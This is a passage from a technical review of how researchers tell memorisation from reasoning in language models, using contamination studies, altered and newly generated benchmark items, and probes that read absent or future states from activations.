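*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that reworded copies of test items are widespread in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had tried hard to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on such copies raised scores on MuSR, a set of reasoning questions about long stories, by up to 22 percentage points, while scores on a control test stayed flat. Training on a realistic number of copies also raised scores on items from the same test that had no copies in the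 added data. Deleting every test item for which a search finds a copy therefore doesn't fully repair a contaminated test. The paper recommends also reporting scores on a control test from the same field, because a gain on only one of the two tests suggests that the model has learned something narrow.

The companies behind most of the best-known models keep their training data private, so outsiders can't run such a search at all.

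### What counterfactual memorisation measures

Even when an item was in the training data, the model might have answered it correctly without having seen it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines a quantity that separates the two cases. Let $A$ be the training procedure and $L(f,x)$ the accuracy of a model $f$ on an item $x$. Then

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[L(A(S),x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\,[L(A(S'),x)],$$

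where $S$ is a random selection of training data that includes the item and $S'$ is one that leaves it out. This is the expected accuracy on the item with it in training, minus the expected accuracy without it.

Suppose a laboratory trains 40 small models, each on a random half of its data. Each of two three-box puzzles happens to be in the training data of exactly 20 models.

| Puzzle | Right answers from models trained with it | Right answers from models trained without it | Counterfactual memorisation |
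|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 |
| B | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |

Success on puzzle B hardly depends on having seen it in training, but success on puzzle A does, because models not trained on A do little better than guessing among three boxes. A tester with only one model, trained on both puzzles, would expect it to do equally well on each and could miss this difference.

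"Counterfactual" here describes the experimenter's comparison between models trained with and without the item, not the model's reasoning. A network that fails every question beginning with "if" could still have a score of 0.55 on puzzle A.

The comparison is too expensive for large models. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, needed 50 retrained models to measure 50 passages exactly, although each model had only 124 million weights. They therefore propose a check that needs only the finished model. If a passage consists of an opening $p$ and a continuation $s$, they compute

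$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)},$$

where $P(s)$ is the average probability that the model gives to $s$ after many randomly chosen openings. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" just because that name is common. The ratio is then low, and the continuation is no sign that the model has memorised the passage. Across the 50 passages the ratio went fairly closely with counterfactual memorisation, with a correlation of 0.71. In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, between 55 and 90 per cent of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled as memorised failed the new criterion.

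The ratio works better for passages of text than for puzzles. A model that works out that the coin is in the green box will give "green" a high probability after this puzzle and a low one after random text, but so will a model that has memorised the answer. For puzzles, the probability that the model gives to the wording of the question is more useful. If this is much higher for one published puzzle than for others from the same template, the model has probably seen that puzzle. But this is only evidence of exposure, and puzzle B shows that exposure may make almost no difference.

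### Rewording and small edits

A tester who can't examine the training data can reword a test item without changing its answer. A model that has stored only the original wording should then fail, while one that works out the answer should still succeed. But the gains on MuSR suggest that learning from one wording can help a model with another, so success on a reworded item rules out only word-for-word recall.

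A stricter test changes a detail of the puzzle so that the correct answer changes too. In the puzzle about Mia, the coin ends up in the green box. If her second swap involves the green and red boxes instead, the coin stays in the blue box, where the first swap put it. A model that repeats a memorized "green" will then be wrong.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used both kinds of change to separate recall from unwritten reasoning. They tested three models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on school mathematics problems in eleven languages. The models sometimes gave the right answer even when they had no room to write any reasoning. They might have calculated these answers internally, or recalled them from training data, since the problems have been public for years. For each model and language, the researchers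 took the problems the model had solved this way within ten attempts and made two altered copies of each. One was a paraphrase. In the other, they changed a single number so that the answer should change too.

The largest model, with 32 billion weights, solved 81 per cent of the English paraphrases without written reasoning. On the problems with a changed number, it gave the original problem's answer 32 per cent of the time without written reasoning and 20 per cent with it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised some answers but largely recompute them.

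The 32 per cent is an upper limit on recall, because about a tenth of the edited problems kept their old answer, and an occasional arithmetic slip in ten attempts could also produce the old number. The measure counts only old answers, so a model that avoids the old answer has not necessarily found the new one. The result for paraphrases is harder to explain by recall, although it rules out only recall of a stored string. Some of the 19 per cent of failures may be due to chance, because the researchers chose problems that each model had solved at least once, and a model that solves a problem in one set of ten attempts may fail in the next. A tester can measure how often this happens by running the unaltered problems a second time.

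### Changing the rules

A changed-rule variant keeps a problem's wording but changes an assumption people normally make, so that the familiar answer is wrong. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on eleven such tasks. In one, the models judged chess openings with the knights' and bishops' starting positions swapped. The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9.

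Base 9 has no digit for nine, so the number after 8 is 10, and each place is worth nine times the one to its right. The numeral 27 means two nines and seven, or 25 in base 10, and 62 means six nines and two, or 56. Their sum is 81, or nine nines, so 27 + 62 = 100 in base 9. A model that recalls the base-10 sum, or adds the numbers in base 10, will answer 89.

A low score in base 9 could also mean that a model hadn't understood the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a "counterfactual comprehension check", a much easier question whose answer differs under the two rules. For addition, they asked which whole number follows a given one. GPT-4's results were as follows.

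| Base | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums right, answering directly | 82% | 23% | 100% | 38% | 63% |
| Sums right, when told to think step by step | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
| Comprehension check right | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

GPT-4 passed 90 per cent of the checks in base 9 but got fewer than 40 per cent of the sums right, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of its drop in accuracy. Claude passed fewer than half of the checks in base 9, so its score of about 1 per cent or less on the sums is harder to interpret.

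Wu and colleagues concede that base 9 might be harder than base 10, partly because its sums have more digits on average. But GPT-4's scores in other bases suggest that this difficulty is not the main reason it did worse in base 9. By the same reasoning, base 8 should be slightly harder than base 9, yet GPT-4 did much better in base 8. It also did better in base 16 than in base 11. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, and hardly anybody uses 9 or 11, so GPT-4's scores follow how common a base is more closely than how difficult it is.

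The gap was even larger on a spatial task. With the usual compass directions, GPT-4 placed all three objects correctly 98 per cent of the time when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers rotated the directions by 180 degrees, it succeeded 9 per cent of the time, although it always correctly identified which way each direction now pointed.

These failures don't show that GPT-4 had only stored answers. It scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, and it got 88 per cent of the base-9 sums right when the prompt included 16 worked examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can occur together, in different proportions. They also distinguish recalling an answer from relying on a procedure that works only under the usual rules. For example, a model that has never seen 27 + 62 can still get it wrong in base 9 by carrying at ten instead of nine.

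The models in this experiment are now outdated. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) later ran a similar test on smaller models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. When problems had contrary-to-fact rules, accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion weights and from 64.2 to 36 per cent for one with 3 billion. The paper attributes the fall to recitation, citing the models' written reasoning as evidence.

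Changing a task's rules excludes more than small edits do, because it can expose a memorised procedure as well as a memorised answer. However, a changed rule may not be new to the model, as the results in base 8 suggest. These tests can also require more than the claim being tested does. A model that reverts to ordinary compass directions may still represent where the objects are under those directions, so its failure is evidence that it can't use the representation flexibly, but not necessarily that it has no representation.

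### Generating new items

A tester can use a template to write new items after a model's training has ended. For the three-box task, these can easily repeat old items, because the original template produces only 108. Choosing three colours from a list of twenty (1,140 ways) and three objects from a list of thirty (4,060 ways) gives about 4.6 million combinations. At 108 items each, that makes some 500 million items, so a randomly chosen one is very unlikely to have appeared anywhere.

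In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular public test of school mathematics. They replaced the names and numbers with variables and generated 50 versions of each question, keeping the steps needed to solve it the same. They then compared each model's score on the original 100 questions with its average on the new versions.

| Model | Original questions | New versions |
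|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 88% | 82.1% |
| Mathstral 7B | 80% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% |

Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought some of the original questions had probably leaked into training data, and that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning formally.

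The differences in the table are less certain than they look. Mathstral's 80 per cent comes from only 100 questions, so its standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100} = 0.04$, or four points, and its six-point drop is only 1.5 standard errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treats the original score as exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, objected to this, and the later version of *GSM-Symbolic* concedes that its results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. Comparing each question with its own variants would be more sensitive than comparing two overall scores, because some questions are hard in every version.

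The new questions also have more three-digit answers and fewer one- and two-digit answers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the models they checked add numbers of this size almost perfectly. Arithmetic errors are therefore unlikely to explain a large drop, though they could explain a drop of two or three points.

*MemoReason*, published in September 2026, applies the same method to whole documents. It uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, with twelve questions about each. It then replaces the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, ten times per document, following rules that keep the text coherent. For example, if the original listed fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new figures also had to add up. A language model drafted the material, and fifteen people checked it and changed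 almost half of the questions and answers.

All nine models in the study did worse on the invented versions of reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details. The average losses were between 6.5 and 8.1 points. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, fell from 95.7 to 92.3 per cent. More reasoning didn't remove the difference, as GPT-OSS-20B lost 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at high.

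The researchers then checked how often the models' wrong answers about the invented versions were the true answers from the original article. This happened in only 1 to 3.2 per cent of the reasoning questions that each model got wrong. The researchers conclude that familiarity helps the models in some way, but that copying stored answers is not the main cause of the errors.

This is good evidence about the errors, but weaker evidence about how the models answered the original questions. Once an invented mission replaces Apollo, nothing in the document prompts a model to recall facts about Apollo, even if it used them to answer the original questions. The models in Liu and colleagues' test gave old answers much more often, perhaps because only one number had changed and the rest of the problem was still familiar. As *MemoReason* replaced more of the details, accuracy fell until about half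 were new and then partly recovered, which also suggests that a mixture of familiar and changed details is especially hard for models.

The score on the invented versions is more useful to a tester because the model could not rely on stored answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 92.3 per cent of those questions correctly, so recall is not needed to explain most of its success on the real articles.

Using new test items rules out recall of their specific answers, but the model may still have trained on thousands of similar items. A model trained on many box-swapping puzzles may have learned a general method, in which case its success isn't recall, or it may have learned a shortcut that works for one template.

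### A problem nobody had solved

Even if nobody has written down a particular box puzzle, people have long known how to solve puzzles of its kind. An open mathematical problem has no known solution, and often no known method for finding one.

The Jacobian conjecture in algebra was such a problem. It concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture says that if such a map has a certain property, which makes it reversible near every point, then another map of the same kind reverses it everywhere. One map that has the property but cannot be reversed is enough to refute this. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample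 is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

Fable could not have recalled the counterexample from a published solution, because the problem was still open. It could have recalled other material, such as partial results, failed attempts and constructions from neighbouring fields. Human mathematicians also draw on such material, and doing so doesn't make the result any less new.

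The result still doesn't show what the network represented, because the check applies only to the finished map, regardless of how it was found. A model may construct such a map through a long series of written steps or by running programs to test candidates, and either would do much of what an inner stand-in might otherwise do. Tao's remark makes blind search unlikely, but many other processes could lead to the same map. An experimenter also has nothing to vary in a single discovery, whereas with three boxes they can move the coin and see whether the activations change with it.

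### How to read a drop in score

A lower score on altered items could come from recall, greater difficulty or misunderstood instructions, so the drop alone doesn't show which is responsible. Another part of *GSM-Symbolic* shows how easily a tester can choose the wrong explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to each question that was meant not to affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's "were a bit smaller than average". The right total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9 to 63.1 per cent, and the researchers took such falls as evidence that models don't understand the mathematics.

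*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests another explanation for the drop, that the added clauses were ambiguous. Because the original questions were never released, its author generated 945 new ones and had GPT-5.5 remove any in which a reasonable reader might think the added clause mattered, which left 117. One rejected clause said that officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and confirmed them as worth two points instead of three, which could change his total. On the full set, the drop was about as large as in the original study. On the 117 clear questions, it was at most two percentage points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This was true of GPT-4o as well as two newer models, so progress since 2024 can't be the reason. A second model kept 36 per cent of the questions, compared with GPT-5.5's 12 per cent, and the drop disappeared on that set too. A test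 of 117 questions could miss a small effect, but the large drop seems to have come mostly from ambiguous wording.

The three explanations lead to different predictions about other measurements. Suppose a model gets 95 per cent of a set of published three-box puzzles right, but its score falls to 50 per cent when the tester adds the instruction "Carry out the swaps in reverse order". In Mia's puzzle, this instruction changes the answer from green to blue, because the green and blue boxes trade contents first, which leaves the coin in red, and the swap of red and blue then moves it to blue.

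In 36 of the 108 items, both swaps involve the same pair of boxes and the order makes no difference, so the tester drops these. In each of the other 72, the original answer, the reversed answer and the coin's starting place are three different boxes. A model that recalls the published answer or ignores the new instruction will give the original answer, while a model that merely loses track of the coin should divide its errors between the two wrong boxes.

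To tell the first two explanations apart, the tester writes 72 new puzzles with the same swaps but different colours and objects, and asks them in both orders. The tester also asks a separate comprehension question about which swap Mia makes first. The figures below are invented, but they show roughly the results to expect if each explanation alone caused the drop.

| Measurement | Recall | Greater difficulty | Misunderstood instruction |
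|---|---|---|---|
| Published puzzles, original order | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Published puzzles, reverse order | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| New puzzles, original order | 75% | 95% | 95% |
| New puzzles, reverse order | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Errors on published reversed puzzles that give the original-order answer | 83% | 50% | 95% |
| Errors on new reversed puzzles that give the original-order answer | 50% | 50% | 95% |
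| Comprehension question right | Nearly always | Nearly always | About half the time |

Many published comparisons report only the first two rows, which are identical in every column. The new puzzles in the original order can be used to identify recall, because they are no harder and no less clear than the published ones. With 72 puzzles in each group, a difference of 25 points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

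A real model may show a mixture. It may also answer the comprehension question correctly but still give the original-order answer on most new puzzles. The model can state the rule and can't be recalling answers to puzzles that didn't exist, so the most likely cause is a habit of working through swaps in the order of the text. GPT-4 may have had a similar habit when working in base 9.

If the errors point to difficulty, the tester can check by keeping the reversed order but dropping the strange instruction: "Mia swapped the contents of the green and blue boxes. Before that, she had swapped the contents of the red and blue boxes." The model must still reorder the swaps, but now it only has to follow ordinary English. If it scores 50 per cent here too, the difficulty is the reordering itself.

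### A direction for recall in the activations

All this would be unnecessary if a tester could see from the activations whether a model was recalling an answer. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) made a claim that seems to promise this. A layer's activations define a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The claim is that inputs that require reasoning and inputs that require memory lie apart along a single direction in this space. One simple way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activations for one group from the average for the other:

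$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{recall}}.$$

How far a new input lies along $d$ then gives it a score.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested this idea on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. A single direction sorted 99.75 per cent of them correctly, matching a probe that used all 1,024 numbers in the layer. In a version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a single direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it was a different direction. The average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and in the middle layers it fell as low as 0.17. A tester therefore can't assume that a direction found before further training will still work afterwards.

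A more basic problem is that the direction might separate mathematics problems from trivia questions by subject and have little to do with how the model finds its answers. The two groups use different words, and a simple classifier that used only the words in the questions sorted 96 per cent of them correctly. Nabi recognises this problem and claims only to have separated the two groups of tasks.

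The labels also don't show whether the model recalled an answer or reasoned it out. Some of the mathematics problems came from GSM8K, which Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected had leaked into training data, so the model may have recalled their answers. It may also have answered some trivia questions by reasoning from other facts. An experimenter looking for a direction for recall itself would need questions on the same subject and in the same form, with independent evidence of which answers the model had recalled. The published and new box puzzles could meet these requirements if the model's errors on the reversed versions had already shown that it was recalling the published ones.

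## Reading absent and future states from a network's activations

A model that names the right box on newly written puzzles has somehow computed the coin's location, but its answers don't show whether any of its activations represent that location, or at what point in the text they start to. Testers look for such a representation with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a chosen property from the activations. A probe is easy to train, but its score means little until the tester knows what it would have scored if the network had no such representation.

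### Training and testing a probe

For the three-box task, the procedure might run as follows:

1. Choose the target, such as the box that holds the coin after both swaps.
2. Choose a position in the text, such as the last token of the prompt.
3. Run the model on many puzzles and save the activations at that position from every layer.
4. For each layer, train a probe on some of the puzzles.
5. Score the probe on puzzles of kinds it has not met.

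The simplest probe is linear. It computes

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, training adjusts the numbers in $A$ and $b$, and softmax turns the three resulting scores into probabilities for the three boxes. The weights of the model itself stay fixed.

The probe's position in the text matters because the output step after a language model's last layer is linear. Just before the model writes "green", a linear probe on that layer will therefore find "green" whatever happened earlier. Probing at the end of the story, before the question, is a stricter test. The model has not yet been asked about the coin, so a probe that finds the coin's box there has found more than an answer the model is about to write.

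The split between training and test puzzles matters just as much. The 108 two-swap puzzles contain only nine different sequences of swaps, each in twelve versions that differ in where the coin starts and which box each sentence names first. If the tester splits the puzzles at random, nearly every test puzzle will have another version of its sequence in the training set, and the probe can succeed by memorizing which wordings go with which box. The tester should put all twelve versions of a sequence in the same set, so that the test uses only sequences absent from training.

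The puzzles also make it hard for a linear probe to work out the answer itself. The answer depends on the combination of the starting box and both swaps, so a probe that could read these facts only separately would do no better than chance.

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) is a small example of the whole procedure. Lee wrote 17 families of statements, each with an original such as "This sentence is false", three rewordings and a similar statement that made sense. Lee then trained a probe to separate coherent statements from incoherent ones, using activations from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, at the last token before the model's answer. No family appeared in both training and test. At the best layer, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of statement) was 79 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Classifiers that used only the words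 or letters of the statements reached at most 52 per cent.

Lee had tried 35 depths in the network, so the best result could have been luck. To check, Lee shuffled the labels within each family 1,999 times and retrained the probe each time. No shuffled version did as well as the real one, which gives a probability of 1 in 2,000, or about 0.018 after multiplying by 35 to allow for the choice of depth. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. A flaw in the materials is harder to rule out. Lee wrote every coherent statement as a control to match an odder original, so the probe may have detected something about how the controls were written rather than their coherence.

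### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with many adjustable numbers can learn a task by itself, using the activations only to identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They were reading parts of speech from ELMo, an earlier network for text. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one of the 45 parts of speech at random and gave that label to every occurrence of the word, so that "dog" might count as an adverb throughout. These labels have nothing to do with language, and a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define

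$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the largest one raises accuracy by a tenth of a point but lowers selectivity by 21.5 points. The large probe's 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, since the same probe does nearly as well at predicting nonsense labels. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate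 on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to tell words apart.

To adapt this to the boxes, a tester could write puzzles about thirty objects and give each object a random box as its control label. "Coin" might be labelled "red box" in every puzzle, wherever the coin ended up. A probe that scored 85 per cent on the real locations and 45 per cent on the control labels would have a selectivity of 40 points. If it scored 85 and 83, the tester should switch to a simpler probe.

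*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal probe for the task only memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity was misleading. A new kind of probe scored 74 per cent on the random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations that make words easy to identify will help any probe to memorise random labels, but the definition of selectivity attributes that success entirely to the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still presents control tasks as the way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the network.

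A bigger gap for absent states is that a control task measures how well a probe memorises, but does not detect whether the probe works out the state itself. A probe that worked out "Friday" from other readable facts about Ana's trip could have excellent selectivity, because the control task's random labels can't be worked out from anything. A tester therefore also needs to know what a similar probe can recover from the text alone, and from a network with the same structure but random weights.

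### States that the text implies

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) ran both of those comparisons on two language models, BART and T5, using two kinds of text. Each Alchemy text first describes the contents of several beakers, then how people drain, pour and mix them. The TextWorld texts are transcripts of a text adventure in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. "You pick up the key" implies that the chest is now empty, but the transcript doesn't state this.

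The linear probe classified one proposition at a time, such as whether the second beaker holds two units of green liquid. For Alchemy, it used only the activations at the words that first described that beaker. BART and T5 process the whole input text before generating output, so activations at an early word can reflect later events. The figures below are for T5 after further training on each kind of text.

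| Source of the prediction | Alchemy: single beakers | Alchemy: complete states | TextWorld: single objects and pairs | TextWorld: complete states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guessing the most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

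The main probe recovered a complete state at most 53.8 per cent of the time, although using only the last mention of each object raised that to 58.6 per cent. This measure is strict because, as with Yang and Ettinger's boxes and keys, a state counts only if every fact in it is right. The comparison with random weights is more informative. For single beakers, T5's training added only about 11 points to what the same probe could extract from an untrained network.

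The researchers then wrote two Alchemy texts with the same opening, one ending with somebody draining the first beaker and the other with somebody draining the second. In T5's run on the first text, they replaced the activations for the second beaker's description with those from its run on the second text. Neither text said that both beakers were empty, but 75 per cent of the instructions T5 then wrote were consistent with both being empty. Without the replacement, the figures for the two texts were 38 and 29 per cent. Li and colleagues point out that this leaves open the important question of whether the models' mistakes come from errors in the states the probe reads.

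The best-known result of this kind comes from Othello-GPT, a network with 25 million weights trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello. In Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own colour. Each move is recorded as one square, but it can change the colour of discs on many others, and a disc can change colour several times in a game. The list of moves therefore determines who owns each square but does not record it. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), more than 99 per cent of the moves the network predicts are legal, although it was never given the rules.

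*Emergent World Representations* (2022), the study that introduced the network, trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer did this accurately, but linear probes did poorly. The researchers then edited the activations until they corresponded to a board that the moves so far had not produced. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. The board was counterfactual only for the experimenters, because nobody had prompted the network to consider a hypothetical position.

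A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because they had the wrong labels. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is. To read "black", a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which is the same kind of problem as the two-input task that no single layer can solve. The original probes with a hidden layer could do this. With the labels changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe succeeded, and the researchers could control the predicted moves by adding simple vectors to the activations. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe works even on a version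 of the network with only one layer.

The evidence from Othello-GPT meets more of this reference's requirements than the evidence from most language models. The board state is never given in the input and takes many successive updates to work out, the encoding is simple enough that the probe can't be doing much of the calculation, and editing the encoding changes the network's behaviour as predicted. But training a network only to predict Othello moves strongly favours representing the board, so the result doesn't show that a general language model tracks the states of coins and beakers as accurately.

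### How far ahead future text is readable

The next paragraph of a story is strictly absent, because nobody has written it yet. The network's activations must contain some information about it, since they determine the probabilities of the next token. It is less clear how far ahead that information reaches, and whether it goes beyond what a reader could guess from the text so far.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed two models on twelve tasks while the models wrote out their reasoning. In one task, Parity, the model goes through a sequence digit by digit to determine whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times. The researchers used a probe to predict the final answer along the way. For the smaller model, which had extra training on the tasks, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 after both the third-last and second-last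 digits, and 0.97 after the last. Xu and colleagues conclude that models plan only a short way ahead and mostly prepare the next step.

Parity is an extreme case, because a count that is missing one digit gives no information about whether the total will be even. The models also did little better than chance on Parity when answering without written steps. They could not compute the answer internally, so there was no answer for the probe to detect. On general knowledge questions, which need less calculation, the probes beat chance from the first few tokens of the reasoning, but they were still less accurate than the model's immediate answers.

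In the same study, the probes could predict how long the written reasoning would be on Parity, but this is weak evidence of a plan. Longer digit sequences lead to longer reasoning, and the sequence's length is already clear from the prompt. On Cycle, a task about routes in which the input gives no such clue, the predictions were poor.

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the whole next paragraph from Llama 3.2 3B's activations at a paragraph break. They used two methods. The first copies the activations into an otherwise empty prompt and lets the model continue. The second trains a linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, and a separate program turns that summary back into text. They scored how similar each recovered paragraph was to the real one.

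| Source of the paragraph | Similarity to the real one |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map from the activations | 0.55 |
| The full preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations at the break are thus about as informative as seeing the next five tokens. Attempts to recover an outline of the whole answer from the end of the prompt usually yielded the general subject but few details. A separate test on Gemma 2 9B used paragraphs on pairs of unrelated topics. The second topic barely showed in the activations just before the break (a similarity of 0.12) but appeared at the break (0.48).

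The comparison with an empty prompt is a lenient test, because anyone who had read the earlier paragraphs could also guess a good deal about the next one. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairer comparison. Four open models wrote 500 stories each, and another model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each event by whether it changed a character's inner life, a relationship or the outside world. Probes used the activations at the end of each event to predict the labels of later ones. For comparison, the researchers trained two predictors on numerical summaries of the same text, made by a separate model.

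In all four models, the probes outperformed a predictor based only on label frequency for at least four events ahead. They outperformed the two text predictors only on the next event, by a modest 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. So most of the apparent foresight probably reflects how stories tend to go. For example, a quarrel makes a reconciliation more likely, whether or not the network's activations already encode one. The two text predictors are only particular ways of predicting from the text, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge, and a better one might remove the remaining advantage. Jung and colleagues also pushed activations along a direction taken from a probe for relationship events. This changed the share of such events in stories by OLMo 3.1 but not in stories by Gemma 4, whose probes had been the most accurate.

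How far ahead future text can be read also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small networks on an artificial grammar and on finding routes through a graph of numbered points. With the grammar, the information in the prompt's activations about later steps fell to about a fifth within ten tokens. With four-point routes whose first and last points were given, the activations carried more information about the third point than about the second, as one would expect if the network worked backwards from the goal.

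Their route problems also bear directly on counterfactual states. Each problem had two correct routes and one decoy, and the decoy shared no points with the correct routes. On problems that the network solved, the researchers asked whether its activations before it wrote anything carried information about the correct route it did not take. They used no probe. A program compressed the activations into one code from a fixed list, a second program did the same for routes, and the researchers computed the mutual information between the two sets of codes. They report

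$$\frac{I(\text{activations};\ \text{unused correct route})}{I(\text{activations};\ \text{decoy})}.$$

For networks trained with standard next-token prediction, the ratio was 7.60 on short routes and 1.45 on long ones. These networks found a correct route in 92 per cent of the short problems and 60 per cent of the long ones, so the signal was weaker where the networks performed worse.

A ratio above 1 means the network treats a usable route differently from a useless one even when it doesn't take the usable route, but it may not have evaluated that route as an option. A network that marked every point between start and goal would get a high ratio without comparing routes, and it may also be possible to infer the unused route by elimination. In Sion's terms, the experiment is evidence of content but not of processing or guidance.

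Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that a model's planning horizon lengthens as it writes. They had two models produce 69 sequences of 60 guesses at the heights of random people, and used the activations to predict later numbers. Predictions were worse for more distant numbers. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens they improved over the sequence, until the activations accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in the numbers for one model and almost all of it for the other. These figures need caution because each regression could draw on more than 3,500 activations to fit 69 values, and Yan and colleagues describe no test on sequences the regression had not seen. If the models fell into repetitive patterns, later numbers would also have become easy to predict from the text alone.

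None of these studies shows a model choosing a distant word and then writing towards it. The best evidence of that comes from interventions on models writing rhyming poetry.

### Whether activations mark a state as not actual

A model that works out where the coin would have been if Mia had skipped a swap must keep that location separate from the real one. Recent work has found several related markers in activations, but none that quite separates what is true from what is merely supposed.

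In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in activations that separate four kinds of event. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable. As in the work on recall, each direction was an average difference in activations. Here the difference was between matched sentences, measured at the final full stop. They classified a new pair of sentences by checking which one's activations lay further along the direction.

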